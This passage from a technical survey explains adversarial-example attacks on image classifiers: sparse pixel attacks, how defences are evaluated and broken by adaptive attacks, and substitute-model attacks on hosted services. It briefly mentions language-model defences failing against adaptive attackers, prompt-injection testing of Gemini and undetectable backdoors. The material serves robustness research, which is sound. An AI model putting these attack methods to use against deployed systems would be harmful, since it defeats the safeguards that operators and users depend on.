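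### Faster variants of JSMA

Later versions of JSMA narrowed the gap while keeping most of its speed. Wiyatno and Xu's Maximal JSMA can raise or lower pixel values and considers every class as a possible target at each step. On one MNIST network, using probabilities, it needed 14.1 pixels on average, compared with 17.9 for ordinary JSMA with the easiest target. With logits, ordinary JSMA needed 52.0 pixels, whereas Carlini and Wagner measured 20 for the easiest target, so results for the same attack can differ widely between networks and implementations.

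Wiyatno and Xu also contradict Carlini and Wagner on defensive distillation. On an MNIST network distilled at a temperature of 100, they found that the logit version still fooled the network on every image, changing 37.1 pixels on average.

Combey and colleagues tested both of their corrections to the saliency map. Weighted JSMA weights the rival classes by their probabilities. Taylor JSMA also accounts for how far each pixel can still rise, which brings its ranking closer to ordering pixels by gain, the optimal order for a linear model. The next table shows targeted attacks on test images, with at most 112 changes allowed.

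| Attack | MNIST: success | MNIST: average L0 | CIFAR-10: success | CIFAR-10: average L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 87.3% | 44.6 | 84.9% | 46.1 |
| Weighted JSMA | 97.0% | 38.1 | 95.0% | 38.8 |
| Taylor JSMA | 98.7% | 35.5 | 97.0% | 37.5 |

The averages include only successful attacks, so they probably understate the improvement, because the newer variants also succeeded on harder cases where JSMA failed. Each step takes about as much computation as in JSMA, but the newer variants need fewer steps. Taylor JSMA was 1.4 times as fast as the original when both processed images one at a time.

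These JSMA variants are much faster than Carlini and Wagner's attack but change somewhat more colour values. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, Carlini and Wagner's attack changed an average of 25 colour values but took about an hour and a half to attack one image with all nine targets, compared with 100 seconds for the variants. Combey and colleagues found a similar trade-off in untargeted attacks on 1,000 photographs of traffic signs.

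| Attack | Success rate | Average L0 | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted JSMA | 91.4% | 20.7 | 1 hour |
| Untargeted Taylor JSMA | 96.9% | 15.9 | 11 minutes |
| Maximal JSMA | 98.4% | 19.0 | 2 hours 5 minutes |
| Maximal Weighted JSMA | 99.4% | 15.5 | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack | 97.8% | 13.6 | 72 hours |

The slower attack is usually impractical for a developer who wants to attack thousands of images or produce new adversarial examples throughout training, though an attacker altering a single image can wait for it.

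### Attacks with a fixed pixel budget

To measure robust accuracy, researchers only need to know whether changing k pixels is enough to make the network misclassify an image, not the smallest number of pixels that would do so. The standard attack for L2 and L∞ budgets is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes a small step that raises the loss and then moves the image back to the nearest point within the budget.

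An L0 budget does not suit PGD because the budget is non-convex. If two altered images each differ from the original in 20 pixels, an image halfway between them can differ in 40. As a result, PGD easily gets stuck on a poor choice of pixels.

Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, deal with this by separating the colours from the positions. Their attack, sPGD, writes the change as

δ = p × m

where p holds a possible change for every pixel, and the mask m is 1 for at most k pixels and 0 for the rest. PGD can update p directly, because the only limit on a chosen pixel is the valid colour range. For the mask, sPGD keeps an adjustable score for every pixel, updates the scores using the gradient and selects the k highest. A small change in the scores often leaves the selection unchanged, so the attack draws new random scores when the mask has stayed the same for three steps.

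One version of sPGD updates p only at the selected pixels. A second, "unprojected" version updates p everywhere, so that a newly selected pixel already has a useful colour. Zhong and Liu run both versions, having found that they succeed on different images.

Sparse-RS (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses no gradients. It changes k random pixels to random extreme colours, then repeatedly swaps some of them for others, keeping a swap only if the loss improves. Although Sparse-RS is a black-box attack, it outperformed every white-box attack in the paper's comparison on CIFAR-10 with 24 changes. It also showed that some MNIST models were less robust than researchers had believed.

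Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, return to looking for the smallest change. The L0 distance has no useful gradient, because it jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as a feature changes, so their attack minimises a smooth approximation. Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, use an approximation of this kind that is easy to write down. A feature that changes by d counts as

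1 − exp(−d²/(2s²))

which is 0 for an unchanged feature and nearly 1 for any change much larger than s. As s shrinks, the total approaches the L0 distance. Replacing d² with the sum of the squared changes to a pixel's three colours makes the formula count pixels instead of colour values.

The current standard for measuring robustness to a few changed pixels is sparse-AutoAttack, which Zhong and Liu built from Sparse-RS and both versions of sPGD. An image counts as robust only if all three attacks fail on it.

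### How well derivatives predict a full pixel change

*Sparse-AutoAttack* needs several attacks because each one misses images that another can break. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) attributes these misses to how the attacks use derivatives, and proposes replacing them with a single attack, Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS). The analysis uses the margin, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit. An untargeted attack succeeds when the margin falls below 0.

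Suppose that an attacker changes one pixel's colours by v. The gradient predicts a change in the margin equal to the sum of each colour's derivative times its change. The paper proves that

|true change − predicted change| ≤ λC/2

where C is the number of colours, usually 3, and λ limits how quickly the gradient changes as the pixel changes.

To see why, we can move the colours steadily from their old values to the new ones. A fraction t of the way through, the gradient has changed by at most λt‖v‖, where ‖v‖ is the L2 norm of the full change. The margin's rate of change therefore differs from the prediction by at most λt‖v‖². Averaging over t from 0 to 1 gives an error of at most λ‖v‖²/2. Each colour changes by at most 1, so ‖v‖² is at most C.

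An L∞ attack with a budget of 8/255 changes each colour value by at most about 1/32 of its range. Compared with a full-range change, the predicted effect of one pixel is 32 times smaller, but the error bound is about 1,000 times smaller. Derivatives are therefore much more reliable for many small changes than for the few large ones that JSMA makes.

The bound guarantees that changing a pixel will help if the predicted gain is greater than λC/2, but gives no guarantee for smaller gains. The paper does not estimate λ, and ReLU networks are only piecewise smooth, so the bound shows how predictions can fail but not how often.

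To measure that, the paper uses a search on separate images, stopped before step 1,000, and compares the predicted and true effects of changing each remaining pixel at that point. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect positive linear relationship between the two, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

| Networks | Correlation between predicted and true effect |
|---|---|
| Nine CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist L2 or L∞ attacks | 0.10 to 0.28 |
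| Standard CIFAR-10 network | −0.09 |
| Two CIFAR-10 networks trained against sPGD | −0.29 and −0.13 |
| Five ImageNet networks | −0.21 to 0.04 |

The highest-ranked pixels could be especially misleading. On one robust ImageNet network, the gradient predicted that the top 0.1% of pixels would each lower the margin by 0.074 on average, but they raised it by 0.020.

These measurements show that a greedy attack can have very poor guidance on the images that take longest to break. They were taken after hundreds of unsuccessful steps, so they do not measure how accurate JSMA's first choice is on an unaltered image.

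Derivatives were often better at identifying which changed pixels to restore than which new pixels to change. On the four robust ImageNet networks, the rank correlation between a pixel's predicted and true contribution was 0.63 to 0.65 for changed pixels, compared with 0.06 to 0.12 for pixels the search might add. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack uses the same kind of estimate to choose which pixels to restore, which may be one reason it changes fewer pixels than JSMA.

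### Proposing with the gradient and accepting with the loss

GRS uses derivatives to suggest changes, but runs the network to decide whether to keep them. It begins with k random pixels in random colours and repeats four steps:

1. Choose some changed pixels to restore and the same number of unchanged pixels to replace them. The choice is random but favours pixels that the gradient ranks highly.
2. Set each colour of the new pixels to 0 or 1, whichever the sign of its derivative favours.
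3. Run the network on the new image and calculate its loss and gradient.
4. Keep the new image if the attack's loss has improved. Otherwise return to the previous one, and avoid proposing the same pixels again until a swap succeeds or too few untried pixels remain.

The number of swapped pixels starts at 80% of k and falls as the attack proceeds.

A temperature, T, controls how closely the random choice of pixels follows the gradient's ranking. A pixel with a standardised score of z has a weight of exp(z/T). When the attack chooses new pixels, T is 4, so a pixel scoring two standard deviations above average is only 1.6 times as likely to be chosen as an average one. When it chooses pixels to restore, T is 1 and the ratio is 7.4. The attack follows the ranking more closely when restoring pixels because that ranking proved more accurate.

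The fourth step matters most, as a simplified calculation in the paper shows. Suppose that an image has 1,024 pixels, that 50 of them are helpful, that an attack with a budget of 20 needs at least 10 helpful ones, and that the gradient gives no information. An attack that accepts every proposal would need about 70 million steps, because it has to find 10 helpful pixels at once. An attack that keeps only improvements needs about 300 steps, because it can collect them one by one.

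sPGD accepts every step. When GRS did the same in experiments, the share of images it failed to break rose by 9 to 29 percentage points.

### Results on current networks

The main comparison covers 18 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with up to 10,000 steps per attack. GRS was stronger than sparse-AutoAttack, or within one percentage point of it, in 17 settings, and its advantage was statistically significant in eight. GRS takes the equivalent of 30,000 runs of the network per image, while sparse-AutoAttack can take 70,000.

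The table gives robust accuracy in seven of the settings, so lower figures mean stronger attacks. The sPGD column shows the better of its two versions.

| Network | k | sPGD | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack | GRS | σ-zero | GreedyPixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 5 | 8.7% | 6.8% | 5.7% | 6.0% | 26.7% | 61.1% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L∞ attacks | 20 | 9.4% | 7.2% | 6.3% | 4.6% | 23.3% | 49.3% |
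| CIFAR-10, trained against L2 attacks | 20 | 5.8% | 10.9% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 26.9% | 58.4% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against sPGD | 20 | 75.0% | 35.2% | 35.2% | 34.8% | 78.4% | 73.5% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against sPGD (TRADES variant) | 20 | 80.5% | 61.4% | 61.3% | 58.0% | 85.8% | 83.3% |
| ImageNet, standard | 50 | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 5.7% | 42.2% |
| ImageNet, robust XCiT | 50 | 30.5% | 40.3% | 28.4% | 26.4% | 37.2% | 58.6% |

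TRADES is a form of adversarial training that balances accuracy against robustness, and XCiT is a type of image network. The comparison somewhat disadvantages σ-zero, which minimises the number of changed colour values without a target pixel budget.

The first network trained against sPGD has a robust accuracy of about 75% when tested only with sPGD, but Sparse-RS, which does not use gradients, reduces it to 35%. This is a clear sign of gradient masking. With a budget of 30 pixels the gap is wider, at 72% under sPGD and 19.5% under Sparse-RS. The network resists the attack it was trained on much better than it resists changes to a few pixels in general.

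*Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) reports the same pattern on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. With 10 changed pixels, a network trained against sPGD had a robust accuracy of 57% to 58% under sPGD and 41.6% under Sparse-RS.

On the TRADES variant, GRS beats Sparse-RS by 3.4 points even though the gradient's predictions are negatively correlated with the true effects. The GRS paper does not explain why. In its tests, using the gradient to choose pixels and using it to choose colours both help on this variant, so the gradient contains useful information that single-pixel correlations do not measure.

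GreedyPixel tests the idea behind saliency maps most directly. It ranks the pixels by their gradients at the unaltered image, then changes them one at a time in that order without revising the ranking. In this comparison it could use only the first k pixels in the ranking. On the standard CIFAR-10 network with k = 10, it failed to fool the network on 36.8% of images, while sparse-AutoAttack failed on 0.1%. So for more than a third of the images, changing ten pixels was enough to fool the network, but GreedyPixel failed with the ten it ranked highest.

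JSMA recalculates its ranking after each pair of changes, so it should do better than GreedyPixel, though the GRS paper does not test it. But unlike GRS, JSMA keeps changes that have not helped.

### The remaining gap

Even the strongest of these attacks do not always find the smallest possible change. On the ImageNet XCiT network, robust accuracy was 28.4% under sparse-AutoAttack and 26.4% under GRS, but only 23.4% when both attacks were run on each image, because each missed adversarial examples that the other found.

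Gaps this small can still change which network looks more robust. Under sparse-AutoAttack, the CIFAR-10 network in the table trained against L∞ attacks has a robust accuracy of 6.3%, compared with 4.7% for the one trained against L2 attacks. Under GRS the order reverses, with 4.6% and 6.4%. When an image has to survive both attacks, the two networks are nearly equal, at 3.8% and 3.9%.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, propose measuring how far an attack is from the best known result. They run many attacks on each image and keep the smallest change that fools the network. They call these smallest changes the attack frontier.

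| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels changed by attack A | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Pixels changed by attack B | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Frontier | 2 | 4 | 6 |

They then plot robust accuracy against the budget and compare the areas under the curves. If the network classifies all the unaltered images correctly, the attack's score is

(E − area for the attack) / (E − area for the frontier)

where E is the smallest budget at which the frontier reaches a robust accuracy of 0. Here E is 6. The area under each curve is the average distance, with any distance above 6 counted as 6, which gives 4.33 for A, 4.67 for B and 4 for the frontier. Attack A therefore scores 0.83 and attack B 0.67. An attack that matched the frontier on every image would score 1.

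The frontier consists of the smallest changes the attacks found, so smaller ones may exist. If changing a single pixel were enough to fool the network on image 3 and both attacks missed it, the scores would stay the same. Adding more attacks can lower the frontier, but showing that no smaller change exists requires a certificate, which is a proof about the network itself.

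## White-box access and what a robustness claim asserts

Most of the attacks described so far need the network's weights. Developers who run such attacks on a network may want to show only that attackers will not find adversarial examples within the budget, or that none exist, which is much harder to prove.

### The 2015 taxonomy of attackers

Papernot and colleagues classified attackers by what they want and what they know. They listed four goals:

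1. Confidence reduction: make the network less sure of its answer.
2. Misclassification: make the network give any wrong answer.
3. Targeted misclassification: produce an input, which may be meaningless to a person, that the network assigns to a chosen class.
4. Source/target misclassification: alter a particular input, such as an image of a 3, so that the network assigns it to a chosen class.

Most researchers now call the fourth goal a targeted attack. The taxonomy also has five levels of attacker knowledge, ordered roughly from strongest to weakest.

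| Level | What the attacker has | What the attacker can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and architecture | The data, the training method and the complete trained network | Reproduce the whole system |
| Architecture | The complete trained network | Run the network and calculate its derivatives |
| Training data | Similar data, but not the network | Train other networks that approximate it |
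| Oracle | The network's answers to inputs of the attacker's choice | See how changes to an input affect the answer |
| Samples | Inputs and answers that the attacker did not choose | Look for patterns, probably with little success unless there are very many samples |

JSMA pursues the fourth goal with the second level of knowledge. It requires knowing the network's layers and units and its trained weights and biases, but not the training data, which influence the Jacobian only through the weights. Papernot and colleagues write that it works "solely by using knowledge of the DNN architecture", but they define "architecture" to include the weights and biases, while today the word usually means only the arrangement of layers and units.

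### Existence and search

Suppose that a developer calls a network robust on some image with a budget of k changed pixels. This could mean either of two things:

- No adversarial example exists within k changed pixels of the image.
- An attacker with a certain kind of access, making a certain amount of effort, will not find one.

Whether an adversarial example exists depends only on the network, the image and the perturbation budget, so publishing the weights would not create one. But finding one also depends on the attacker's knowledge and algorithm, so a claim that attackers cannot find one can become false if the weights leak or a better algorithm appears.

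A single adversarial example within the budget refutes the claim that none exists, however the attacker found it. An example that changes 11 pixels does not refute a claim about changing at most 10. Confirming the claim takes a proof or an exhaustive search, and the search would have to cover about 2 × 10²² ways to choose 10 pixels from an MNIST image, as well as the possible values for those pixels.

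Developers may care whether an input that causes a failure exists even if they expect no attackers. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random cases. A million random tests have only a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, whereas an attack searches for one directly.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, put a number on the difference between existence and search. They define a model's obscurity to an attack as

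obscurity = L − L̂

where L is the average loss at the worst input within the budget, and L̂ is the average loss at the input that the attack finds. If every misclassification counts as a loss of 1, obscurity equals the robust accuracy measured under the attack minus the true robust accuracy. The exact value is usually unknown, but any stronger attack shows that it is at least a certain size. Uesato and colleagues repeated earlier evaluations of several defences and then ran their own attacks.

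| Defence | Accuracy in the repeated evaluation | Accuracy under the new attack | Obscurity to the earlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression, ImageNet | 15% | 0% | 15 points |
| High-level guided denoiser, ImageNet | 75% | 0% | 75 points |
| Adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 47% | just under 47% | between 0 and 47 points |

The high-level guided denoiser is a network that cleans each image before another network classifies it. The earlier evaluation had attacked only the classifier and then passed the altered images through the denoiser. Uesato and colleagues attacked the two networks together as a single network.

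Attacks limit the true robust accuracy from above, and certificates limit it from below:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy measured under any attack

If a certificate covers a correctly classified image, no adversarial example exists within the budget, so the image counts towards the true robust accuracy. If no adversarial example exists, every attack fails, so the image also counts towards the measured accuracy. The certified, true robust and measured accuracies must all refer to the same images and budget.

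For example, suppose that certificates cover 300 of 1,000 test images and that the model still classifies 600 correctly under an attack. The true robust accuracy is then between 30% and 60%. The 300 images that the model classifies correctly under the attack but that have no certificate may or may not have adversarial examples, and only a stronger attack or a better proof can show which.

### Adversarial examples that nobody can find

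A claim about search can be true even when adversarial examples exist. Cryptographers rely on a similar gap: an attacker could in principle decrypt a message by trying every key, but not in any realistic time. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, proved that a classifier can have this kind of protection against changes that are small by L0 distance. They begin with a classifier that is accurate but vulnerable, and modify the task:

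1. Every genuine input comes with a digital signature, a short code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check.
2. The classifier rejects the input if the signature does not match.
3. If it matches, the classifier gives the same label as the original classifier.

The original adversarial examples still exist, but each now needs its own valid signature. An attacker with unlimited time could find the signature by trying every possibility, and because signatures are short, replacing one changes few features. An efficient attacker cannot forge a signature without breaking the cryptography. In the full construction, each input also carries the key for checking its signature, encoded so that replacing the key requires changing many features.

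The classifier contains no secrets, so publishing its weights would not weaken this protection. But the protection works only if someone trustworthy signs the inputs, and the images from a car's camera are unsigned. Garg and colleagues also constructed a task in which the classifier is not allowed to reject any input, but they leave open whether computational difficulty can protect practical tasks such as image classification.

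An earlier paper, *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018), proved that limiting attackers to efficient computation does not make classifiers robust for some kinds of data. If the n features are statistically independent and the classifier already makes errors on a fixed share of inputs, an efficient attack can find adversarial examples by changing at most a constant times √n features. For 784 features, √n is 28. The theorem does not cover real images, because their neighbouring pixels are far from independent.

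Testing for robustness can also be computationally infeasible. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, it may be impossible for any efficient tester to distinguish a robust classifier from one in which every input has an adversarial example.

Few defences make attacks difficult in this sense. Athalye and colleagues argue that a network is not more robust than another just because finding an adversarial example for it takes ten seconds instead of one. They also reject threat models that limit an attacker to fewer than several thousand steps.

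### The argument for white-box testing

Researchers usually test defences by giving the attack full access to the model. Carlini and colleagues say that robustness to white-box attackers implies robustness to black-box ones, but not the reverse. The argument for relying on a white-box test has three premises:

1. Attackers may learn everything about the model, because secrets leak or can be rebuilt.
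2. An attacker who knows more can do everything that an attacker who knows less can do.
3. The test used the best attack that full knowledge allows.

If all three are true, a model that passes the test is safe from every attacker with the same goal and budget, and a test that gives the attacker less access might miss a real danger.

### Whether secrets leak

Kerckhoffs's principle, from 1883, is that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows how it works. Cryptographers publish their algorithms and keep only the keys secret. Carlini and colleagues apply the same rule to defences against adversarial examples and say that even a black-box threat model should assume the attacker knows the defence's algorithm.

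They allow a defender to keep a small secret if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker cannot extract any information about it by querying the system. Adding the same random numbers to every output fails the second condition, because an attacker who knows what the output should have been can find the numbers by subtraction.

Athalye and colleagues accept threat models with secret weights, provided that the attacker knows the network's architecture (here only the layout) and training algorithm and can query the model. Weights work poorly as a cryptographic key, although a developer could argue that they are like one. Replacing them means training another network, and adversarial examples made for the old one may transfer to it. An attacker can also use the network's outputs to train a substitute model.

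Random choices that the defence makes afresh for each input meet both conditions, but they do not necessarily help. One group of ImageNet defences altered images before classification, in some cases randomly. Their developers said that hiding the random choices was "particularly crucial", and reported accuracy above 60% for the strongest versions. Athalye and colleagues reduced the strongest defence's accuracy to 0% by averaging gradients, a method they also used against another defence, random resizing and padding. In that case they counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the altered image ten times out of ten, and the attack succeeded on every image.

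Randomness in a defence can help an attacker. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, found that one randomised defence misclassified unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could submit the same image repeatedly until the defence made a mistake. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of an error, 20 attempts have a 64% chance of producing at least one.

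### Whether more knowledge always helps

An attacker who has the weights can run the network and look only at the labels. A white-box attacker can therefore use any black-box attack, and can run it on a private copy without a query limit.

This works only if the white-box attacker knows everything the other attacker knows, which is not true of every pair of levels in the 2015 taxonomy. JSMA's attacker has the weights but may not have the training data, so an attacker with only the data could train a substitute network that JSMA's attacker could not. A white-box test meant to cover all weaker attackers should therefore include the training data, as NIST's definition of white-box knowledge does.

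The premise is about what attackers can do. It does not guarantee that a particular attack using the weights will be stronger than one that doesn't use them.

### Whether the test used the best attack

A white-box attacker can also run attacks that use no gradients, so the best white-box attack must reduce a network's robust accuracy at least as much as any gradient-free attack does. If a gradient-free attack leaves a lower robust accuracy than the white-box attack a tester ran, the tester did not use the best white-box attack.

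*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports that networks trained against sPGD resisted it far better than they resisted Sparse-RS, which uses no gradients. Developers have sometimes published similar warning signs about their own defenses. For thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training, they reported 80% accuracy under their white-box attack but 67% on adversarial examples transferred from another network.

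Even rounding can cause gradient masking. If the two-input network with Z₁ = 4x₁ + x₂ and Z₂ = x₁ + 3x₂ rounds both logits to two decimal places, the logits change in steps of 0.01, so their derivatives are 0 almost everywhere and JSMA cannot rank the features. But an attacker who runs the network with x₂ = 0.5 and again with x₂ = 0.6 can still see the class 1 logit rise by 0.1 and the class 2 logit by 0.3.

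k-Winners-Take-All, one of the defences Tramèr and colleagues examined, disrupts gradients on purpose. In each layer it keeps only the largest outputs and sets the rest to 0. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs survive, so the gradient describes the network only very close to the image. The developers reported 13.1% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training and 50.0% with it. Tramèr and colleagues estimated the average slope over a wider region, using 20,000 random changes to each image, and reduced these figures to 0% and 0.16%.

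A white-box attack that does better than a gradient-free one may still not be the best attack. Uesato and colleagues found that the adversarially trained network in their table had 47% accuracy under PGD and 51% under a gradient-free attack. The gradient-free attack succeeded and PGD failed on only 0.2% of images. They called this evidence "far from conclusive". Carlini and colleagues note that gradient-free attacks tend to fail on randomised models.

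### Adaptive attacks

Researchers design attacks for the specific defence being tested, to make it more plausible that the test used the best attack. Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of the defence and limited only by the threat model. If the developers then change the defence, they need a new attack to test it.

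Tramèr and colleagues report that almost no developers tested their defences with adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Yet Tramèr's team broke thirteen defences, almost all of which had been tested this way.

One defence combined an ordinary classifier with a set of detectors, one for each class. It accepts a label only if the detector for that class accepts the image. The developers' attack first made the classifier give a wrong label and then tried to raise the score of a detector for any wrong class. But if the classifier has labelled a cat as a dog, raising the truck detector's score does not help. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose one wrong class, pushed both the classifier and that class's detector towards it, and repeated the attack for every other wrong class. With the detectors set to reject 5% of unaltered images, robust accuracy fell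 from 30% to 11%.

Mixup Inference, another of the thirteen defences, blends each image with others before classifying it. Its developers measured 63.4% accuracy against attackers who did not know about the defence and about 57% against their own adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues found it suspicious that knowing about the defence helped the attacker so little. The developers had averaged the results of several unsuccessful attacks, so Tramèr and colleagues instead included the blending in every step of a single attack. Accuracy fell to 43.9%, barely above the 42.5% measured for the same network without the defence.

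### Rules for evaluating a defence

Carlini and colleagues turned common mistakes into a checklist. Together with the lessons that Tramèr and colleagues drew from their thirteen cases, it gives rules such as these:

- Attack the complete defence, including any step that alters the input, and use a loss that measures progress towards a successful attack.
- Try several different kinds of attack, including some without gradients. A network may have learnt to resist only the attack used in its training.
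- Run each attack for long enough. If doubling the number of steps breaks more images, the attack had not finished. White-box attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet usually need fewer than 1,000 steps, but some defences have required a million.
- Increase the budget until accuracy falls to the level of guessing. An attacker who can change every pixel by 0.5 can turn any image solid grey, so a higher accuracy at that budget means the attack is faulty.
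- Combine the results image by image. If two attacks each fool the network on a different half of the images, both give an accuracy of 50%, but the true robust accuracy is 0%.
- Test any new attack on a network already known to be vulnerable.
- Publish the code and the trained network. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding defences as attacking them.

Comparing similar attacks can also reveal errors in the code. The choice of loss usually changes PGD's success rate by only a few percentage points, but in one of the thirteen evaluations PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with one loss and more than 32% with another. Tramèr and colleagues found that the developers' version of PGD left out the step that keeps only the sign of each derivative.

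Carlini and colleagues warn that a useless defence could pass every item on their checklist, and that some of the strongest defences do not pass them all. Tramèr and colleagues go further and argue that for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. Defensive distillation was an accidental example, since it stopped JSMA without being robust. Tramèr and colleagues therefore treat existing attacks only as a preliminary check. AutoAttack had been run on four of the thirteen defences they studied, and it only partly broke two that they then broke completely.

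Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody could automate adaptive attacks. Language-model agents have since broken some published defences, so designing an attack no longer always takes a human expert. But even a carefully designed attack gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone could do much better against the defence with detectors, because the defence was simple and running their attack for longer lowered its accuracy by only about one percentage point. They wrote that without a certificate, their evaluation "will ultimately always be empirical".

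Defences for language models have the same problem. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that twelve such defences failed against adaptive attackers, although the original evaluations of most of them had reported almost no successful attacks.

### Whether white-box tests exaggerate the danger to hosted models

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can object that attackers will never have white-box access. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) says that the most relevant threat to real-world AI systems comes from attacks that use only the model's decisions.

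The high-level guided denoiser supports the company's case. It won a competition in which the attackers had no access to the defended networks and did not know which defence they faced. It performed well against more than 100 attacks, although Uesato and colleagues later reduced its accuracy to 0% with white-box access. The denoiser did protect against the competition's attackers, and the white-box result does not measure that protection. Uesato and colleagues themselves describe the denoiser as progress against black-box attacks.

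But black-box tests can also use weak attacks. The denoiser's 75% accuracy on transferred examples is only an upper limit on its accuracy against black-box attackers, who might do better by querying the defended network directly. Tramèr and colleagues found that the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so such attacks usually cannot disprove a claim of 50% robust accuracy or less. Attacks that use only the network's predicted labels can do as well as gradient-based ones if they run long enough.

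Attackers may also know the defence even when the weights are secret. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes tests of defences for Gemini, Google's hosted model, using attacks designed around those defences. The stated purpose was to avoid security through obscurity.

A company's strongest argument is that an attacker needs many queries. According to Carlini and colleagues, black-box attacks often take over 100,000 queries, and a company can limit how many it answers. It could then make a testable claim, such as 80% robust accuracy against an attacker who sees only labels and sends at most 1,000 queries per image. A white-box accuracy of 0% would not refute that claim, but the protection could disappear if the weights leaked.

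## Black-box access: attacks through queries and substitute models

An attacker who doesn't have a network's weights cannot compute its Jacobian with the chain rule, and so cannot run JSMA on it directly. The attacker can instead train another network and attack that one, estimate derivatives from the model's outputs, search for adversarial examples without derivatives, or reconstruct the weights. The feasible options depend on what the model returns and how many queries the attacker can make.

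### What a black box returns

Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, use a scale with five kinds of answer, from least to most informative:

1. The predicted label.
2. The label and its probability.
3. The k most likely labels and their probabilities.
4. All the probabilities.
5. The logits.

For the input (0.6, 0.5), the two-input network with Z₁ = 4x₁ + x₂ and Z₂ = x₁ + 3x₂ would return "class 1" at the first level, probabilities of 0.69 and 0.31 at the fourth, and logits of 2.9 and 2.1 at the fifth. The last two levels give similar information. Because log F₁ − log F₂ = Z₁ − Z₂, an attacker can calculate from the probabilities that the logits differ by 0.8, unless the service rounds the probabilities too coarsely. A label gives much less information, at most 3.3 bits when there are ten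 classes.

Some attackers cannot query the target model before the attack. They have to make adversarial examples for another model, trained on similar data, and rely on those examples also fooling the target. Others can send only a limited number of queries, because each one costs money or because the company running the model might notice.

### Training a substitute

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, removed the need for weights, and for a large set of labelled data, with a method that uses only labels:

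1. Collect a few inputs of the right kind, such as ten images of each digit.
2. Send them to the target model and record its labels.
3. Train a substitute model on the labelled inputs.
4. Use the substitute's Jacobian to make one new input from each existing one.
5. Ask the target to label the new inputs, train the substitute again on the larger set, and repeat from step 4.
6. After a few rounds, run a white-box attack on the substitute and send the altered inputs to the target.

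The fourth step is called Jacobian-based data augmentation. If Sᵣ is the set of inputs after r rounds, the next set is

Sᵣ₊₁ = Sᵣ ∪ {x + λ · sign(J(x)[label(x)]) : x in Sᵣ}

Here J(x)[label(x)] is the row of the substitute's Jacobian for the class the target assigned to x, and λ is a step size, usually 0.1. The aim is to query the target on inputs where the output is changing. When Papernot and colleagues queried the target with random noise instead, their substitutes failed to learn.

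Suppose the two-input network is the substitute and the target has labelled (0.6, 0.5) as class 1. The class 1 row for the probabilities is (0.64, −0.43), so the new input is (0.7, 0.4). This step raises the substitute's probability for class 1 and moves the input away from the boundary between the classes, widening the gap between the logits from 0.8 to 1.3. With λ = −0.1, the new input would be (0.5, 0.6) and the gap would shrink to 0.3.

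Papernot and colleagues trained better substitutes by switching the sign of λ every few rounds. After nine rounds, a substitute trained this way matched a neural network's labels on 89.28% of test images, compared with 78.01% when the sign stayed the same. They suggest that repeated steps in one direction push inputs out of their valid range. Steps towards the decision boundary may also help, since labels near it locate it more precisely.

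Each round doubles the set, so n starting inputs become n × 2ʳ after r rounds. The attacker keeps the old labels, which makes this the total number of queries as well. Starting with 100 images takes 800 queries for three rounds, 6,400 for six and 102,400 for ten. To slow this growth, Papernot and colleagues let the set double for the first s rounds and then extended only c randomly chosen inputs per round. The total is then

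n × 2ˢ + c(r − s)

With s = 3 and c = 400, ten rounds take 3,600 queries.

### The attacks on hosted models

In 2016, MetaMind, Amazon and Google each offered a service that trained a classifier on a customer's data and then answered queries. Papernot and colleagues uploaded MNIST images, let each service train a model, and attacked it using only the labels it returned, ignoring the probabilities that Amazon also provided. They made all the adversarial examples in the table with the fast gradient sign method, changing each pixel by up to 0.3 (ε = 0.3). Some of the substitute models used logistic regression, a softmax applied to a single layer of weighted sums.

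| Hosted model | Substitute | Starting images | Queries | Altered images misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMind | Neural network | 150 from MNIST | 9,600 | 84.24% |
| MetaMind | Neural network | 100 drawn on a trackpad | 6,400 | 78.72% |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | 100 from MNIST | 800 | 96.19% |
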